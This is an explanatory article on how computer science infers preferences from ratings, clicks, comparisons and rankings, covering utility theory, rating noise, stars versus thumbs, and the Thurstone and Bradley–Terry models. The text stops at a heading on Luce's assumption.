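# Preferences in computer science: how likes, ratings, rankings and clicks are used to infer what people want

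## What a preference is, and how computer science uses one

In computer science, a preference is an ordering of options by a person or other agent. Many programs use such orderings, including recommender systems (software that selects or orders items for a user), algorithms that assign students to schools, and training procedures that fit chatbots to human judgements. These programs have no direct access to the orderings, so they infer them from preference signals, which are recorded acts such as a star rating, a like, a click, a purchase or a choice between two options. Computer scientists took the formal concept, along with its assumptions, from economics and philosophy.

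One evening on a video service, Joan clicks on a crime series because its picture catches her eye, and stops watching after eleven minutes. She gives a thumbs-up to a documentary about glaciers that she finished the night before. Then she picks a comedy from a row of five titles and watches it until one in the morning, although she had meant to be asleep by eleven. The service records all of these acts, but it is unclear which of them show what she wanted. Her click suggests that she was interested in the crime series, but stopping early suggests that she wasn't, and she gave the thumbs-up to a film she has no plan to watch again.

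### The preference relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing against another. Joan would have a preference in this sense if she liked the glacier film better than the comedy, but just liking the glacier film is not enough. Economists write x ≽ y for "the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them" and use this relation to define strict preference and indifference. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold.

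Theorists usually put two conditions on the relation:

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, since indifference is a judgment about them, but it doesn't allow her to be unable to compare them. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman sees nothing irrational in this and suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies.

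A more ambitious defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then pays to exchange C for B, and then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, which critics dispute. Some failures of transitivity also look harmless. In one example, there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between adjacent cups is indifferent between them, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

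People break both conditions, and programs have to accept their data anyway. In *Learning to Order Things*, Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999) study how to learn a ranking from judgements of the form "this should come before that". They allow the judgements to form cycles, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, and look for an order that agrees with as many judgements as possible.

### From an ordering to numbers

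A utility function u assigns a number to each option. It represents a preference relation if x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states that, for a finite or countable set of options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. To prove that one exists in the finite case, we can score each option by the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. These scores follow the ranking.

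When options vary continuously, no utility function can represent some rankings. In Hausman's example, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties, and both qualities can take any value in a range. A further condition, continuity, excludes rankings like hers. The problem does not arise with a film catalogue, because it is finite.

Suppose Joan ranks *Alien* above *Casablanca* and *Casablanca* above *Titanic*. The first column below shows the numbers from the counting rule, the second shows their cubes, and the third shows them stretched in another way.

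| Film | Counting rule | Cubed | Another numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 3 | 27 | 10 |
| *Casablanca* | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| *Titanic* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three columns represent the same ordinal preference because they put the films in the same order, as would any strictly increasing change of the numbers. The average score of *Alien* and *Titanic* equals the score of *Casablanca* in the first column (2 against 2), is higher in the second (14 against 8) and is lower in the third (5 against 9). A program that averages or subtracts scores therefore relies on the sizes of the gaps between them, which an ordering does not contain.

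Cardinal utility measures how strongly Joan prefers one film to another, but it requires stronger assumptions. The standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. If we set her utility for *Alien* at 1 and for *Titanic* at 0, we can find her utility for *Casablanca* by offering her a choice between *Casablanca* for certain and a lottery that yields *Alien* with probability p and *Titanic* otherwise, and varying p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, then u(*Casablanca*) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Her ranking of gambles has to satisfy extra axioms, chiefly independence, which requires that when two lotteries differ in only one prize, she ranks the lotteries as she ranks the two prizes. As on a temperature scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so au + b serves as well as u for any positive a, but comparisons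 between differences are meaningful. Star ratings don't come from choices between lotteries, so a recommender that treats them as cardinal is assuming that the differences between them are meaningful too.

### Preference as primitive, choice as primitive

A primitive is something a theory assumes rather than derives. Nineteenth-century economists mostly derived preference from pleasure, holding that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should keep to comparisons of better and worse. Preference then became the primitive, and utility became only a record of it. According to Hausman, economists also make the working assumption that preferences are "given", meaning known and fixed before the person chooses. They start from Joan's ranking and work out what she will do when some options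 are unavailable or too expensive.

Paul Samuelson wanted to base consumer theory on what an observer can see. In 1938 he proposed to rid it of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes, and this led to the theory of revealed preference. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands cites a standard graduate textbook to show how economists now teach two approaches, one that starts from the preference relation and another that starts from choice behaviour and makes assumptions directly about it.

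The main assumption, called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if Joan ever chooses x when y is available, then whenever she chooses y with x available, x must also be an acceptable choice. Suppose she chooses *Alien* over *Casablanca*, *Casablanca* over *Titanic*, and *Alien* over *Titanic*. An observer can rank all three films from these choices without referring to her mind. If she then accepts only *Casablanca* when all three are available, she violates the axiom, and no single ranking explains her choices. When the set of options is finite, choices fit some complete and transitive preference if and only if they satisfy the axiom. But this theorem assumes that the observer knows what she would choose from every possible menu of options, while a video service sees only a small fraction of those menus, many of them only once.

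People can also break the axiom for good reasons. A polite guest declines an apple if it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but takes it if there is also an orange.

Hausman accepts the theorem but rejects the definition economists have drawn from it, that preference is whatever choice reveals. Romeo takes poison beside Juliet because he believes she is dead, when she is only drugged. He could in fact have eloped with her, so if choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping, which he clearly did not. Defenders can reply that economists are free to define a technical notion of preference by choice alone. Hausman answers that they don't actually use such a notion, since game theorists, for example, need each player's ranking of outcomes the player never gets to choose between. His argument seems right, and it applies to every click, because a click also depends on what the person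 believes. Joan chose a picture and a title because of a belief about the series that she held for only eleven minutes.

### Three inputs that programs take as given

Recommender research often starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with most cells blank. Joan's row might hold a 5 for *Alien*, a 2 for *Titanic* and nothing for *Casablanca*. Jannach and Adomavicius (2016), in *Recommendations with a Purpose*, describe the predominant form of the task as estimating users' preferences for unseen items, which here means estimating Joan's rating for *Casablanca*. The model treats the 5 as a fact about Joan and leaves out how she arrived at it. Cohen and colleagues treat a user's ratings only as a set of comparisons, so a "7" need not mean the same thing to every user.

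Matching algorithms take whole rank lists as input. The best known is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose two young doctors, Ann and Bob, both rank City Hospital above Lake Hospital, and each hospital has one post. City ranks Bob first, and Lake ranks Ann first. Both doctors apply to City, which provisionally keeps Bob and rejects Ann. Ann then applies to Lake, which keeps her, and the procedure stops. Ann would rather be at City, but City prefers Bob, so no doctor and hospital would both gain by leaving their matches for each other. The procedure uses only the order of each list, so the outcome would be the same if Ann strongly preferred City and Bob preferred it only slightly.

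Developers of AI chatbots collect comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. From many such records, they train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training that almost everyone reduces the judgements to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The form that annotators fill in imposes completeness, a part of preference theory, on such data. Some forms offer a tie, but the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models had no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way, and the records could show neither indifference nor an inability to compare.

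These methods combine the economists' two approaches. The data are recorded acts, as Samuelson wanted, but the model usually contains a hidden utility function of the kind he hoped to remove. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the learner's task as recovering a latent utility function from observed preferences, with noise in the model accounting for some of people's inconsistency. This makes sense if a person's preference ordering existed before the signal did. But *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) raises the possibility that interacting with a recommender helps shape what users prefer, in which case the preferences the system takes as given are partly its own product.

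### Preference, intention and welfare

Joan had a job interview the next morning. Her goal was to be alert for it, and she intended to go to bed at eleven. At eleven, she had a desire to watch another episode. She values learning something from what she watches, which is why she gave the glacier film a thumbs-up. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, probably depended more on sleep than on the comedy.

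Whether Joan preferred to keep watching or to sleep depends on which concept of preference is used. Hausman argues that in economics a preference is a total comparative evaluation, which takes in everything the person considers relevant and, together with beliefs and constraints, determines what she does. In this sense Joan preferred to keep watching, since she knew the time and kept watching. In ordinary speech she could say, without contradicting herself, that she would have preferred to sleep. In a milder example from Hausman, Bonnie stayed in because she had promised to babysit, instead of going out with her friends. Most people would say she preferred to go out, but an economist would say that, given the promise, she preferred to stay in.

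Intentions, goals, desires, values and welfare differ in structure from preferences. An intention commits a person to a plan, and Hausman allows that it may be rational to carry out the plan even when changing course looks better. A goal specifies one outcome to bring about and can leave the others unranked. A person can desire something strongly without comparing it to anything else. Values are standards a person may use to criticise her own rankings, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the common assumption among AI researchers that preferences represent values adequately. Some philosophers define welfare by material conditions and others by mental states such as happiness. Welfare is tied to preference by definition only on the view that it consists in getting what one wants.

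Computer scientists have not distinguished these very carefully. In a survey for database researchers, Stefanidis notes that preferences represent agents' goals in artificial intelligence and soft criteria for queries in databases.

### Sorting the signals

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) applies a distinction from economics to recommender systems. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices, assuming that she chooses what she wants. The two often differ. In an example from Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, a diner claims to want healthy food but orders the cheap burger. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), industry had by then widely dropped systems that use people's ratings because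 they were worse at predicting behaviour. That test favours behavioural data, since behaviour is also what the systems have to predict.

Engineers more often divide the signals themselves. People give explicit feedback, such as stars, thumbs and rankings, to express a judgement. Systems record implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and watch time, from ordinary use. Signals can also be divided into absolute ones, which concern one item, and comparative ones, which relate an item to others. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this difference with an email program. If a user looks down a list of messages and opens the third one first, it is reasonable to infer that the message belonged above the others, but not that it is urgent.

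The timing matters too. A signal that comes before the person has experienced the item can only reflect what she expected of it.

| Signal | Explicit or implicit | Absolute or comparative | Before or after experience | What must hold for it to count as a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | Explicit | Absolute | Usually after | The person uses the scale in the same way from one item to the next |
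| Thumb up or down | Explicit | Absolute | Usually after | The thumb judges the item itself, and is not a request for more or less of its kind |
| Rank list for a matching algorithm | Explicit | Comparative | Usually before | The list gives her true order and not a tactic |
| Choice between two AI answers | Explicit | Comparative | After reading both | She can tell which is better, and judges by her own standard |
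| Click on a single promoted item | Implicit | Absolute | Before | The title and picture describe the item fairly |
| Pick from a displayed list | Implicit | Comparative | Before | She noticed the other options and knew what they were |
| Purchase | Implicit | Comparative, against keeping the money | Usually before | She bought it for herself and could afford the alternatives |
| Watch time or an early stop | Implicit | Absolute | During | Time follows liking, and nothing interrupted her |

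No row is best for every purpose. The *Conclusion* of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) notes that pairwise comparisons are reliable but expensive to collect, while implicit signals are cheap to collect but noisy. It also says that ratings provide cardinal information, meaning how much more a person likes one item than another. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, however, say that if a person's preferences are purely ordinal, the numbers in her ratings mean nothing beyond their order, and that a ranking loses information only if her preferences also differ in measurable strength. Ratings alone can't show which case holds, because the same ratings are consistent with both.

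Joan's click is evidence of what the picture led her to expect. Her stopping early is evidence of what she thought of the series, unless something interrupted her. Her thumbs-up shows that she liked the glacier film, but not whether she liked it more than the comedy. Her pick from the row of five gives four comparisons, one with each title she passed over, provided she looked at them. It doesn't show whether she would rather have gone to bed, because the row did not include that option.

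## What star and thumb ratings measure

To give *Titanic* two stars, Joan has to remember the film, compare it with something, choose one of five labels and decide that answering is worth the effort. The recommender receives only the 2. Each step affects that number, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how much she liked the film.

### From a film to a number

Joan may barely remember the film she is rating. MovieLens, a film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, doesn't stream films, so its members rate what they have watched elsewhere, sometimes years before. In 2023 and 2024, its homepage asked members whether they had seen certain films and, if not, how they expected to rate them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found 238 cases in which a member answered "not seen" about a film they had already rated, a median of 4.2 years earlier.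 Some of these members had presumably forgotten the film, and others may have rated it without watching it.

The standard of comparison varies too. Joan might compare *Titanic* with other romances, with whatever else she saw that month, or with what her friends had led her to expect, and the rating form doesn't specify which to use. If the site displays an average or predicted rating, seeing that number can move her rating closer to it.

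She then has to turn her judgement into a label, and people draw the boundaries between labels in different places. Suppose Joan and Sam both like a film at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Joan gives three stars to anything between 0.5 and 0.75, so she gives the film three. Sam gives five stars to anything above 0.6, so he gives it five. Differences like this can outweigh differences between the items. In the song ratings that *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) analyses, a listener's average rating of other songs predicted their rating of a song better than other listeners' average rating of that song did.

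Most people never provide a label. MovieLens members left 98.8% of three million prompts unanswered, and people are more likely to rate things they expected to like.

Chen and colleagues write the rating that results as a sum of four parts:

y = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously this member rates films, τ is the match between this member and this film, and ε is noise from the occasion, such as her mood, her company and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars. If *Alien* has an appeal of 3.5, Joan is half a star more generous than average, her taste for the film adds another half and a bad evening takes half a star off, she gives it 4. A recommender needs τ to tailor its suggestions to Joan, but it observes only the 4. It can estimate q and μ by averaging over many ratings. Measuring ε requires asking Joan to rate the same film again.

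### Why an average needs more than order

Three people rate two films. Ana prefers film Y, while Ben and Cleo prefer film X.

| Film | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average | Average if the top label counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 | 4.33 |

X leads with the usual numbers. Recoding the top label from 5 to 10 changes nobody's ordering, since Ana still puts Y first and the other two still put X first, but it gives Y a wide lead. The films already tie when the top label counts as 6, so Y leads whenever the step from four to five stars is more than twice as large as any other step. A step that large is plausible for someone like Joan, who saves five stars for her favourites.

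Averaging stars therefore treats them as an interval scale, with equal gaps between neighbouring labels. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that recommender researchers still routinely make this assumption, although ratings are ordinal and the researcher Xavier Amatriain criticised the practice in 2011. Medians avoid the problem in this example. The median is 3 for X and 2 for Y under both codings because it depends only on the order of the labels. Using it still requires assuming that Ana's 3 and Ben's 3 mean the same thing.

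Koren and Sill, in *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, drop both assumptions. They treat the labels as ordered categories and allow each user a different internal scale. Such a model can estimate a hidden score for each film and each person's boundaries, such as Joan's 0.75 and 0.9, so it learns the distance between two labels from the data.

### What centring repairs

The simplest way to correct for differences in generosity is to subtract each person's average rating, μ, from their ratings. If Ravi gives three films 5, 4 and 3 and Mei gives the same films 3, 2 and 1, their averages are 4 and 2. After this centring, both have ratings of +1, 0 and −1, so their original ratings differed only in μ.

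This works because Ravi and Mei rated the same films and spread their ratings equally. If Mei had given 5, 3 and 1, her centred ratings would be +2, 0 and −2, twice as far apart as Ravi's. Dividing by each person's standard deviation would make the two sets match, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly they feel. The ratings alone don't show whether Mei feels more strongly or just uses more of the scale.

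Centring also goes wrong when people rate different films. Someone who watches only films she is fairly sure to love might give 5, 5 and 4. Her average is 4.67, so the film she gave four stars gets a centred score of −0.67, as if she had disliked it. Most recommenders reduce this error by estimating effects for each person and each film together, so that the quality of the films explains part of her high average. Chen and colleagues tested such a baseline on 551 ratings that MovieLens members entered after the homepage prompt. Its predictions correlated at 0.41 with the ratings, compared with 0.31 for the member's average alone and 0.25 for the film's average alone. The members' generosity and the films' general appeal therefore explain some of the variation in ratings, but leave most of it unexplained.

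Subtracting a person's average rating can't make unequal steps on their scale equal, or distinguish between two films they rated the same. It also assumes that their scale doesn't change. *Tensor-based Collaborative Filtering With Smooth Ratings Scale* (2022) argues that one person's scale can shift with time and context. If Joan's scale has shifted, subtracting the average of all her ratings corrects the old ones too much and the new ones too little, or the reverse.

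### How well people repeat their own ratings

When researchers asked people to rate the same films again in 2009, the differences between a person's own ratings had a root mean square (a kind of average that gives large differences more weight) of between 0.557 and 0.8156 stars. *Tensor-based Collaborative Filtering With Smooth Ratings Scale* describes another experiment, in which 212 people re-rated 40 films that they had earlier placed in the middle of the scale. Many changed their ratings within a few weeks. Middling films probably make people look less consistent than they are overall, because a rating of three can move up or down, while a firm favourite tends to stay at five.

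In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people watch trailers for films and television shows and rate them in five rounds. The analysis used only five of the ten trailers. The others were there to make it harder for people to remember their earlier answers. About 35% of participants kept the same rating across rounds, half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

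The newest measurement is larger and covers a much longer period. Chen and colleagues found 1,444 cases in which a MovieLens member rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. On a scale with ten half-star steps, the two ratings were identical 49% of the time and had a correlation of 0.86. That correlation implies that about 14% of the variation in ratings is noise, if both ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent. When a set of films was ranked by the members' first ratings and again by their second, the two rankings agreed on 86% of pairs.

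None of these designs isolates noise completely. Joan may change her mind about a film over three years, which makes her ratings look noisier than they were. If she rates it again after only an hour, she may remember her last answer, and her ratings then look steadier than they were.

Noise in ratings limits how accurately any algorithm can predict them. In 2004, *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* noted that many new algorithms predicted film ratings with an average error of about 0.73 stars, and that they all performed about equally well once properly tuned. The paper speculated that the field was nearing a "magic barrier" set by inconsistency in how people rate. In *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, Said, Jain and colleagues (2012) defined the barrier as the lowest error to expect from any algorithm. They estimated it by asking members of a commercial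 film site for new opinions on films they had already rated.

The calculation is short. Suppose a person's rating of a film varies around a mean m with variance σ². A prediction p then has an expected squared error of

σ² + (m − p)²

The best possible prediction p is the mean m of the ratings a person would give the same film on repeated occasions. The mean squared error is then σ², the variance of those ratings. The barrier, which is the lowest root mean squared error any predictor can reach, is the square root of the average σ² over all pairs of a person and a film. If Joan rates one trailer five times and gives it 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, her mean is 4 and the variance is 0.4, so even a perfect predictor has a root mean squared error of 0.63 on that trailer.

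For their trailers, Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier at 0.733, using only the 213 of 335 pairs of person and trailer in which the ratings varied. If the other 122 pairs count as free of noise, the barrier drops to about 0.58. The 2009 film data give a similar range. Those figures measure the difference between two ratings, which has twice the variance of a single rating if the two are independent, so dividing them by √2 puts the barrier between about 0.39 and 0.58.

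Algorithms had not reached this barrier by the end of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict withheld star ratings. The winning entry had an error of 0.8567. Jasberg and Sizov assumed that Netflix customers were as inconsistent as the people who rated trailers in their study and estimated a barrier of about 0.67, which would have left room for an improvement of roughly 20%. The barrier applies only to systems that make one prediction per person and film. A system with data showing that Joan was watching with a bored friend could predict some of the variation that Jasberg and Sizov treated as noise.

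Noise in ratings can change how predictors rank well before any of them reaches the barrier. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), Jasberg and Sizov scored three simple predictors on the trailer data. One predicted each person's mean rating for the trailer, another repeated the person's first rating, and the third always predicted three stars. Their order changed from one round of ratings to another, and repeating the first rating sometimes did worse than always predicting three.

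### YouTube and Netflix switch to thumbs

In 2009 YouTube published a chart of its video ratings titled *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*. The overwhelming majority of videos had five stars, a few had one, and there was little in between. YouTube concluded that people were using the stars as a seal of approval, and it asked users whether thumbs would work better. On 31 March 2010 it replaced the stars with thumbs. In *YouTube Simplifies UI*, Preimesberger (2010) quotes a product manager as saying that viewers had given more than 90% of videos five stars and most of the rest one.

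YouTube lost little information by replacing stars with thumbs. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers are equally common, and a five-star rating carries about 2.3 bits if all five ratings are equally common. But if 90% of ratings are fives and the rest are ones, each rating carries less than half a bit, and a thumbs up or down records the same information.

Netflix replaced stars with thumbs for a different reason. Its 2017 announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, says that many members were confused about what the stars did. On shopping and review sites, a star rating contributes to a public average, so people rate for the benefit of others. Netflix used stars to personalise suggestions, and the company says people understood immediately that thumbs were for that. In tests, thumbs produced 200% more ratings than stars. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With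 Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that hundreds of thousands of users took part.

Three thumb ratings can carry up to three bits, more than one star rating can, so switching to thumbs could yield more information even if Netflix members had used all five stars equally. But the extra information is mostly about additional films. It doesn't help distinguish a film Joan loved from one she found pleasant enough, because both get a thumbs-up. The 200% measures activity, and the announcement includes no figure for whether the suggestions improved.

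The new buttons also changed what a rating meant. Netflix told members that a thumbs-up meant they liked a title and wanted to see similar ones, and a thumbs-down would remove the title from their homepage. Joan gave the glacier documentary a thumbs-up because she thought it was good, but if she doesn't want more documentaries, neither button expresses her view. In 2022 Netflix restored some of the lost grading by adding a double thumbs-up for titles that members loved. YouTube kept its two buttons but in 2021 stopped showing viewers how many people had disliked a video.

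A service can recover some of the lost detail by combining thumbs from many people whose thresholds differ. Suppose two videos have scores of 0.55 and 0.75. A viewer who approves of anything above 0.5 likes both, and one whose threshold is 0.8 likes neither. Only someone with a threshold between the two scores, say 0.6, gives them different marks and shows which is better. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) shows that if the service doesn't know anyone's threshold in advance, the number of users it needs to rank n items almost perfectly grows as n², whereas direct comparisons need only about n log n questions. For 1,000 videos, ignoring constant factors, that is a million users against some 10,000 comparisons. The model assumes that everyone agrees on the true order and answers without error, so the whole difference comes from the coarse scale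 and the unknown thresholds. Centring doesn't help here either, because videos with the same mark from a user still have equal values afterwards.

The detail lost in switching from stars to thumbs can be harmful. *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*, in the *Journal of Blacks in Higher Education*, describes research on nearly 70,000 customer ratings from a platform for gig workers. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-White workers 4.72, and because of the lower ratings, non-White workers earned 91 cents for each dollar White workers earned. The gap disappeared when the platform changed to thumbs. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* explains that a five-star scale lets subtle bias show. A customer with a slight prejudice can take off one star, but with thumbs she would have to call good work bad. The platform lost little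 useful detail, since 85% of customers already gave five stars, as Murray notes in an article for Rice University's business school.

### Judging predictions by order or by error

If we can't be sure what the distance between two star ratings means, it seems odd to judge a recommender by how many stars off its predictions are. Suppose Joan would give *Alien* 5 stars and *Casablanca* 4, and two systems try to predict her ratings.

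| | *Alien* | *Casablanca* | Root mean squared error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan's ratings | 5 | 4 | | |
| System A | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| System B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Right |

System A has a much smaller error, but it recommends the film she likes less. In *Rank-Preference Consistency as the Appropriate Metric for Recommender Systems*, Nguyen and Uhlmann (2024) argue that rating error is only a proxy for what a recommender needs to get right, and propose counting the pairs of items that a system puts in the wrong order.

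They tested six methods on two public sets of ratings, from MovieLens and the Chinese review site Douban. They withheld two ratings from each selected user, a five and a lower one, and checked which item each method predicted the user would prefer. Two of the methods each follow one simple rule. One assumes that if Alice always rates a point higher than Bob, she will do the same for the next item, and the other assumes that the difference is a constant percentage. Both did about as well as a neural network. All three put fewer pairs in the wrong order than three versions of singular value decomposition, a standard technique that summarises the table of ratings with a small number of underlying factors.

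Nguyen and Uhlmann take this as evidence against rating error as a measure, although such factor methods usually do well on it. But they don't report the six methods' rating errors in the same tests, so the evidence that the two measures disagree is indirect. Order is noisy too, since the MovieLens members reversed 14% of their own pairs. Still, Nguyen and Uhlmann's main argument seems right for a system that only sorts a list, because adding a point to every prediction changes the error but not the order.

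Other systems need the level as well. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) points out that ranking measures ignore the scale of the scores, which makes the output unsuitable for many applications. In advertising, the usual example, an advertiser who values a click at two dollars should pay up to ten cents to show an ad that has a 5% chance of a click. If a model doubles every probability, it still ranks the ads correctly, but the advertiser pays up to twenty cents. The advertiser needs calibration, meaning that predicted levels match what happens. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) gives the example that of 100 cases a model scores at 0.8, 80 should turn out positive. Engineers often train a model to rank, then adjust its scores with an increasing function, which corrects the levels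 and keeps the order.

A viewer can also need to know how much she would like each film. If all five films in Joan's row would bore her, even a perfect ranking won't show her that none is worth watching.

The choice of measure can change which predictor looks best. Chen and colleagues used the 551 later ratings to compare members' own advance guesses with the site's predictions and with several recommenders they had trained. The members' guesses were clearly closer, missing by 0.61 stars on average, while the best recommender missed by 0.72. The guesses also ordered pairs of films for the same member correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders, but that difference could be due to chance. The site's own predictions did badly on both measures. They ordered 56% of pairs correctly and were too high by half a star on average, and films predicted at five stars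 received lower ratings than those predicted at four and a half.

Rating error is most useful when the size of the predicted quantity can be checked. A predicted click probability can be checked by counting clicks. Predicted star ratings can be compared with the average of the ratings that follow, as Chen and colleagues did, but that average again treats the step from four stars to five as equal to the step from two to three.

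## Turning comparisons and rankings into scores

A service can ask Joan whether she liked *Alien* more than *Casablanca*, instead of asking how many stars it deserves. Her answer doesn't depend on where she draws the line between three stars and four. Sam gives five stars freely and Joan saves them for her favourites, but both will pick *Alien* if they liked it more.

A single comparison or ranking gives only the order of the options, but many together can also show how far apart the options are, because people contradict themselves more often when two options are close.

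### Thurstone's noisy values

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces an inner value that fluctuates around a typical level, and that the person picks whichever specimen has the higher value at that moment. The closer the two typical levels are, the more often the fluctuations change the answer.

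In the simplest version of the model, the fluctuations follow a normal curve, are equally large for every specimen and are independent of each other. Then

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical levels, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on the normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of trials in which specimen 1 wins. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent fluctuations has twice the variance of one. If Joan prefers *Alien* to *Casablanca* in 80% of trials, x₁₂ is 0.84 and the films are 1.19 units apart, where a unit is the standard deviation of one film's fluctuations. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

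Thurstone notes in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that there is no objective test of whether such a judgement is correct, so the proportions only record how often judgements agree. The method therefore works for preferences as well as for weights or shades of grey. He thought it would also work for a group of judges, as long as prejudices about particular features did not split the group.

### The Bradley–Terry model

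Programs now more often use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. If we write πᵢ for exp(sᵢ), the same formula becomes πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), so an option with weight 4 has an 80% chance of beating an option with weight 1.

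Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that it and Thurstone's model usually fit data almost identically. Bradley writes in *Paired Comparisons* that the most notable early uses of paired comparison methods were in food technology, market research and sport.

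To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood, which is a sum over all comparisons:

ln L = Σ ln P(winner over loser)

*Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling* (Boroomand and Wright, 2025) gives the slope of this sum. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up by 1 − P(winner over loser) and the loser's score down by the same amount. If *Alien* had a 90% chance of winning, a win pushes its score up by only 0.1, while a loss pushes it down by 0.9. Chess Elo ratings work this way, with an update after each game, as the Stanford textbook's *Conclusion* points out.

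The data determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score does not change any of the probabilities, so programs usually set one score, or the average, to zero. A film's high score therefore means only that Joan prefers it to the others in the set.

Sometimes the data don't determine a finite difference between scores either. If *Alien* wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition that prevents this: however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. Programs can also keep scores finite by penalising very large ones.

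The estimate is infinite because the gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose one option over the other. Nearly everyone offered either $20 or $20.01 takes the extra cent, so the model gives the two sums very different scores, although almost nobody cares about the difference. A large gap shows that people care a lot only if people choose less consistently when they care less. This assumption is often plausible for films, but the comparisons can't test it.

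### A worked example and how it could fail

Suppose Joan compares three films over several weeks. She prefers A to B in 8 of 10 trials and B to C in 7 of 10. Turning the formula around, each gap is the logarithm of wins divided by losses:

- s_A − s_B = ln(8/2) = 1.386
- s_B − s_C = ln(7/3) = 0.847

The gap between A and C is the sum, about 2.23, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 4 to 1 times 7 to 3 is 9.33 to 1. Thurstone's model predicts 91%.

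Joan has not compared A with C yet, so she can use that comparison to test the model's prediction. If A won five of ten trials, that would be only borderline evidence against the model, because scores from so few answers are rough. By the usual approximation, the 95% range for A's chance of beating C runs from about 54% to 99%. With 100 trials for each pair and wins of 80, 70 and 50, chance could not plausibly explain the mismatch.

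The model can also rank the options correctly but give the wrong probabilities. If A beat C in 75% of a very large number of trials, A, B, C would still be the right ranking, but the odds of A beating C would be 3 to 1, not the 9.33 to 1 the model predicts. Hamilton and colleagues show that multiplying odds along a chain is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, so accepting this rule for every three options means accepting the whole model. They quote one mathematician's claim that the rule is the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, and call this "a little bold".

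### Whole rankings and Luce's assumption

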